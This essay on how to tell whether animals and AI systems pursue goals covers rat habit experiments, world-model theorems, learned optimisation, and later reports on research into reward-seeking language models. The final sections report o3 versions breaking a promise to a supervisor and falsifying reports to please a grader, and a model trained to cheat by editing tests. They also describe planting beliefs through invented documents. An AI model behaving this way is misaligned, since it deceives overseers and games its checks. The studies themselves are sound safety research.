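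Habits depend on more than repetition. Adams also trained rats to make 500 presses for only 100 pellets. They still responded to the change in value if the training had taken two days, but not if it had taken ten. Other experimenters found that rats form habits sooner when a press is rewarded only after a certain time has passed than when the reward comes after a certain number of presses.

Dickinson suggested that an animal forms a habit when it no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A practised rat that always presses at the same speed has little chance to notice this connection. Nelson's experiments supported this idea. When he changed how often pressing produced food, or how much food it produced, heavily trained rats again responded to the value of the food.

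Long training usually produces habits, but not on every training schedule. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to perform several actions for different rewards, and the rats still took account of an outcome's value after long training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control even seemed to grow with practice when food depended on the number of lever presses.

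Experimenters can also leave the value of the outcome alone and change what the action does. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and others, rats were trained to press two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each. A sugar solution then began to arrive at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats trained with 120 pellets pressed that lever less, but those trained with 360 did not. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires a system to adapt when its actions have different effects, so by that definition the rats with more training were not acting as agents when they pressed the lever.

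The heavily trained rats had probably not forgotten what the lever was for. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the rats' infralimbic cortex, a small area near the front of the brain, their pressing again depended on the value of the food. Nelson takes this to mean that the habit had suppressed the rats' knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. An animal can therefore have an idea of a result, and behave in a way that usually brings it about, without the idea causing the behaviour.

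### Failures to produce habits in people

People have habits, but experimenters have found them very hard to create. In 2009 Tricomi and others reported success in a study of 31 people, who pressed keys for two kinds of snack over either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

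De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by longer training, without success. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press one foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist, and another pedal when a different signal warned of a shock to the other wrist. Some practised with each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist, and the amount of practice made no reliable difference.

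Another experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials with each signal. Its 72 participants reduced their responses to the harmless signal by 79 per cent. Groups given different amounts of practice did not differ reliably, and if anything the group with the most practice adjusted better than the group with half as much. Two of the other failures were attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

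Later attempts by Pool and others and by Gera and others also found no effect of longer training, but many of their participants went on responding for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. Both teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that these people still wanted the snack. They might have meant to eat it later, or might have stopped eating before they were full.

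To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. In their experiment, 107 students earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same amount, during either 2 or 12 blocks of training. They then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. Longer training again made no difference, and most participants adjusted. Those who did not adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found a similar connection between apparent habits and a failure to make the snack unattractive.

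The devaluation test is therefore more informative when behaviour changes than when it stays the same. If the walker still goes to the shop after a large breakfast, she may be acting out of habit, or she may want bread for tomorrow. An experimenter has to check that the outcome has lost its value for each individual, not just on average.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that changing what an action leads to has not revealed the effect of long training in people either. Experiments that force people to respond very quickly have been more successful, revealing habitual responses that the same people avoid when they have longer to prepare. So perhaps habits do form in the laboratory, but people with enough time can usually override them.

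### Whether success requires a model

If a system succeeds in enough different situations, we might infer without any of these tests that it has some inner model of its surroundings. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to prove this in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

Their theorem concerns a regulator, such as a thermostat, that responds to the state of some system in order to keep an outcome steady. Suppose the regulator does this as well as possible and is no more complicated than it needs to be. Conant and Ashby proved that it then always responds in the same way to the same state. If S is the state of the system and R is the response, then

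R = h(S),

where h is a rule that assigns one response to each state. They called a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". A heater that is on below 20 degrees and off otherwise follows such a rule, although it treats 5 degrees and 15 degrees alike. If being on were the best response at every temperature, a heater that was always on would qualify too. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the actual state of the system. It does not require the regulator to infer that state from incomplete evidence or predict the next one, which is what people usually want a model for.

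Nor does it require an idea of a goal. Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable. By this measure, a heater that always keeps the room at 35 degrees is as good as one that always keeps it at 20, whichever temperature the owner wants.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more substantial result in *General agents contain world models*. They were responding to an old dispute about whether flexible behaviour needs a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them.

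By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of what actions lead to. For each state s and action a, the model estimates the probability P that the next state will be s'. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps in order or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. So if δ is 0.1, the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect one. They prove that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

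√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, we offer the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that a mouse on ice slips a quarter of the time and will pursue any goal we set. We ask it to take ten steps and either slip at most twice or slip more than twice, and to show by its first action which goal it has chosen. The chance of at most two slips is 0.53, so a capable mouse will choose that. If we instead offer at most one slip or more than one, the chance of at most one is 0.24, so it will choose more than one. We can infer from the point where its choice changes that it slips roughly two or three times in ten, and longer sequences give a more exact answer.

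With P at 0.25 and δ at 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.20 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and to 0.06 for one that can handle 101. The limit is also 0.06 for an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one but can handle 901 steps. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore contain a lot of information about its surroundings if it can pursue long enough goals.

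Agents that aim only at the next state are an exception. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It would make the same choice whether two actions had chances of 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful estimates of these chances from the agent's choices, even if it always chooses the best action.

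The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and unchanging probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible events, such as eating a loaf or dying. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of the world, so it does not cover a walker who doesn't know that the shop is shut. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and to randomness.

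### A world model without a goal

Richens and colleagues show that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that we can extract one from a complete record of what the agent would do for every goal. A long enough list of instructions for each goal and situation would also contain a world model in this sense, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent consults the model when it chooses.

More importantly, a world model is not an idea of a goal. A street map shows the way to both the baker's and the post office, but it doesn't specify which one to go to. In the theorem, the goal comes from whoever gives the agent its task. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while their method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal, so we have to know the goal before we can use the method.

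A world model makes it possible to plan a route to a goal. But to find out what the walker is trying to do, we need to know which place on the map is directing the walk, and we cannot learn this from the theorem.

### Search towards a represented objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap is effective at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because it does not search for ways to do so as its designers did.

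By this definition, a car's navigation system is an optimiser because it compares routes to a stored destination. The heater is not, because it has a setting but does not compare alternatives. A rat that presses a lever less after losing its taste for the food may not be one either. The devaluation test shows that information about the food affects the pressing, but not that the rat compares several possible actions.

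Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the process that trains an AI system from the system that results. Training is a search that repeatedly adjusts a network so that it scores better. The finished network may have learned fixed responses that score well, or it may have learned to run a search of its own. If it searches, its objective may differ from the one its trainers used, because several objectives can lead to the same behaviour during training.

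*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin can show that the coin was not directing the program, much as moving the lamp would show which mouse turns towards light. But it leaves open whether the program represented the right-hand end as a goal or simply tended to run that way.

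Rajcic and Søgaard discuss Xu and Rivera's method of training a classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the network is goal-directed. They object that the method depends on which examples of goal-directed systems the researchers choose, and that determining exactly what a goal includes is as hard with this method as with behavioural measures. Even if a classifier correctly detects an idea of a goal, the idea may have no effect on behaviour, a difficulty we also met with the heavily trained rats. Researchers have to alter the idea to find out whether it affects behaviour.

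### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic did this with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the researchers found patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit". This suggests that the model had identified possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one when it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green".

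These changes affected both the ending and the words leading up to it. The word that the model had not yet written therefore shaped the line only through a state that was present before the line began. When the researchers suppressed that state, the model never wrote "rabbit". This is a small but unusually clear example of a design at work, if a design need not be conscious.

The experiment does not establish that the model meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The model had more than one candidate for the last word, which suggests a choice, but it may not have compared and scored complete lines. The researchers also identified the patterns using a simplified substitute for the network, which may have missed other influences on the line. However, they made the changes in the original model, so the effect does not depend on the substitute being complete. An ending for one line of verse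 is also a very short-lived goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model has aims that last from one task to the next.

### What a model believes its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for an aim of that more general kind. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way.

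To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one thing and that the users or developers wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If a model follows the grader, its behaviour should reverse when the grader's supposed preference does.

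The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the instructions for each task, because a model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. They gave the two parties opposite preferences because otherwise they could not have told which party a model was trying to please. In a preliminary experiment, they took a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law favoured a certain way of writing code. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted that style.

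Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences.

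They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which suggests that the later versions had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

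In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When they said the reverse, it did so 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator showed a similar pattern.

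The grader's preferences in these documents were invented. The late version broke promises to win approval that no real grader was offering, just as the walker went out for bread that was not for sale. The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader, so a future reward cannot explain why they behaved differently. However, the experiment is more like moving the cheese than spoiling it, because it changed what the model believed would earn approval, not how much approval mattered to it.

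It also leaves open whether the model treated the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other aims. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as "reward-seeking". They do not claim that every model has this aim, or that any given model has it in every situation.

Caution is also needed because the evidence about how the tendency grows comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training may have had side effects, since both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, but the researchers checked this and found that it did not explain the results.

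When a model shows no difference, the result may be as hard to interpret as when a person keeps pressing for a snack. The model may have no goal involving the grader, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes answered direct questions about the documents correctly but seldom used the information in more complicated tasks. They also expect that more capable models might detect that someone has changed their beliefs.

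Two further results support their interpretation. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a model to cheat on programming tests by editing them. On one matter of style, the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. The documents had not mentioned the cheating model's method, so it had apparently learned something more general than that method.

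The other result, which Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic, comes from altering a representation directly, as in the rhyme experiment. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. An imprecise change to a network could also lower its reward by making it worse at everything, so this result is more convincing alongside the experiments with documents than alone.
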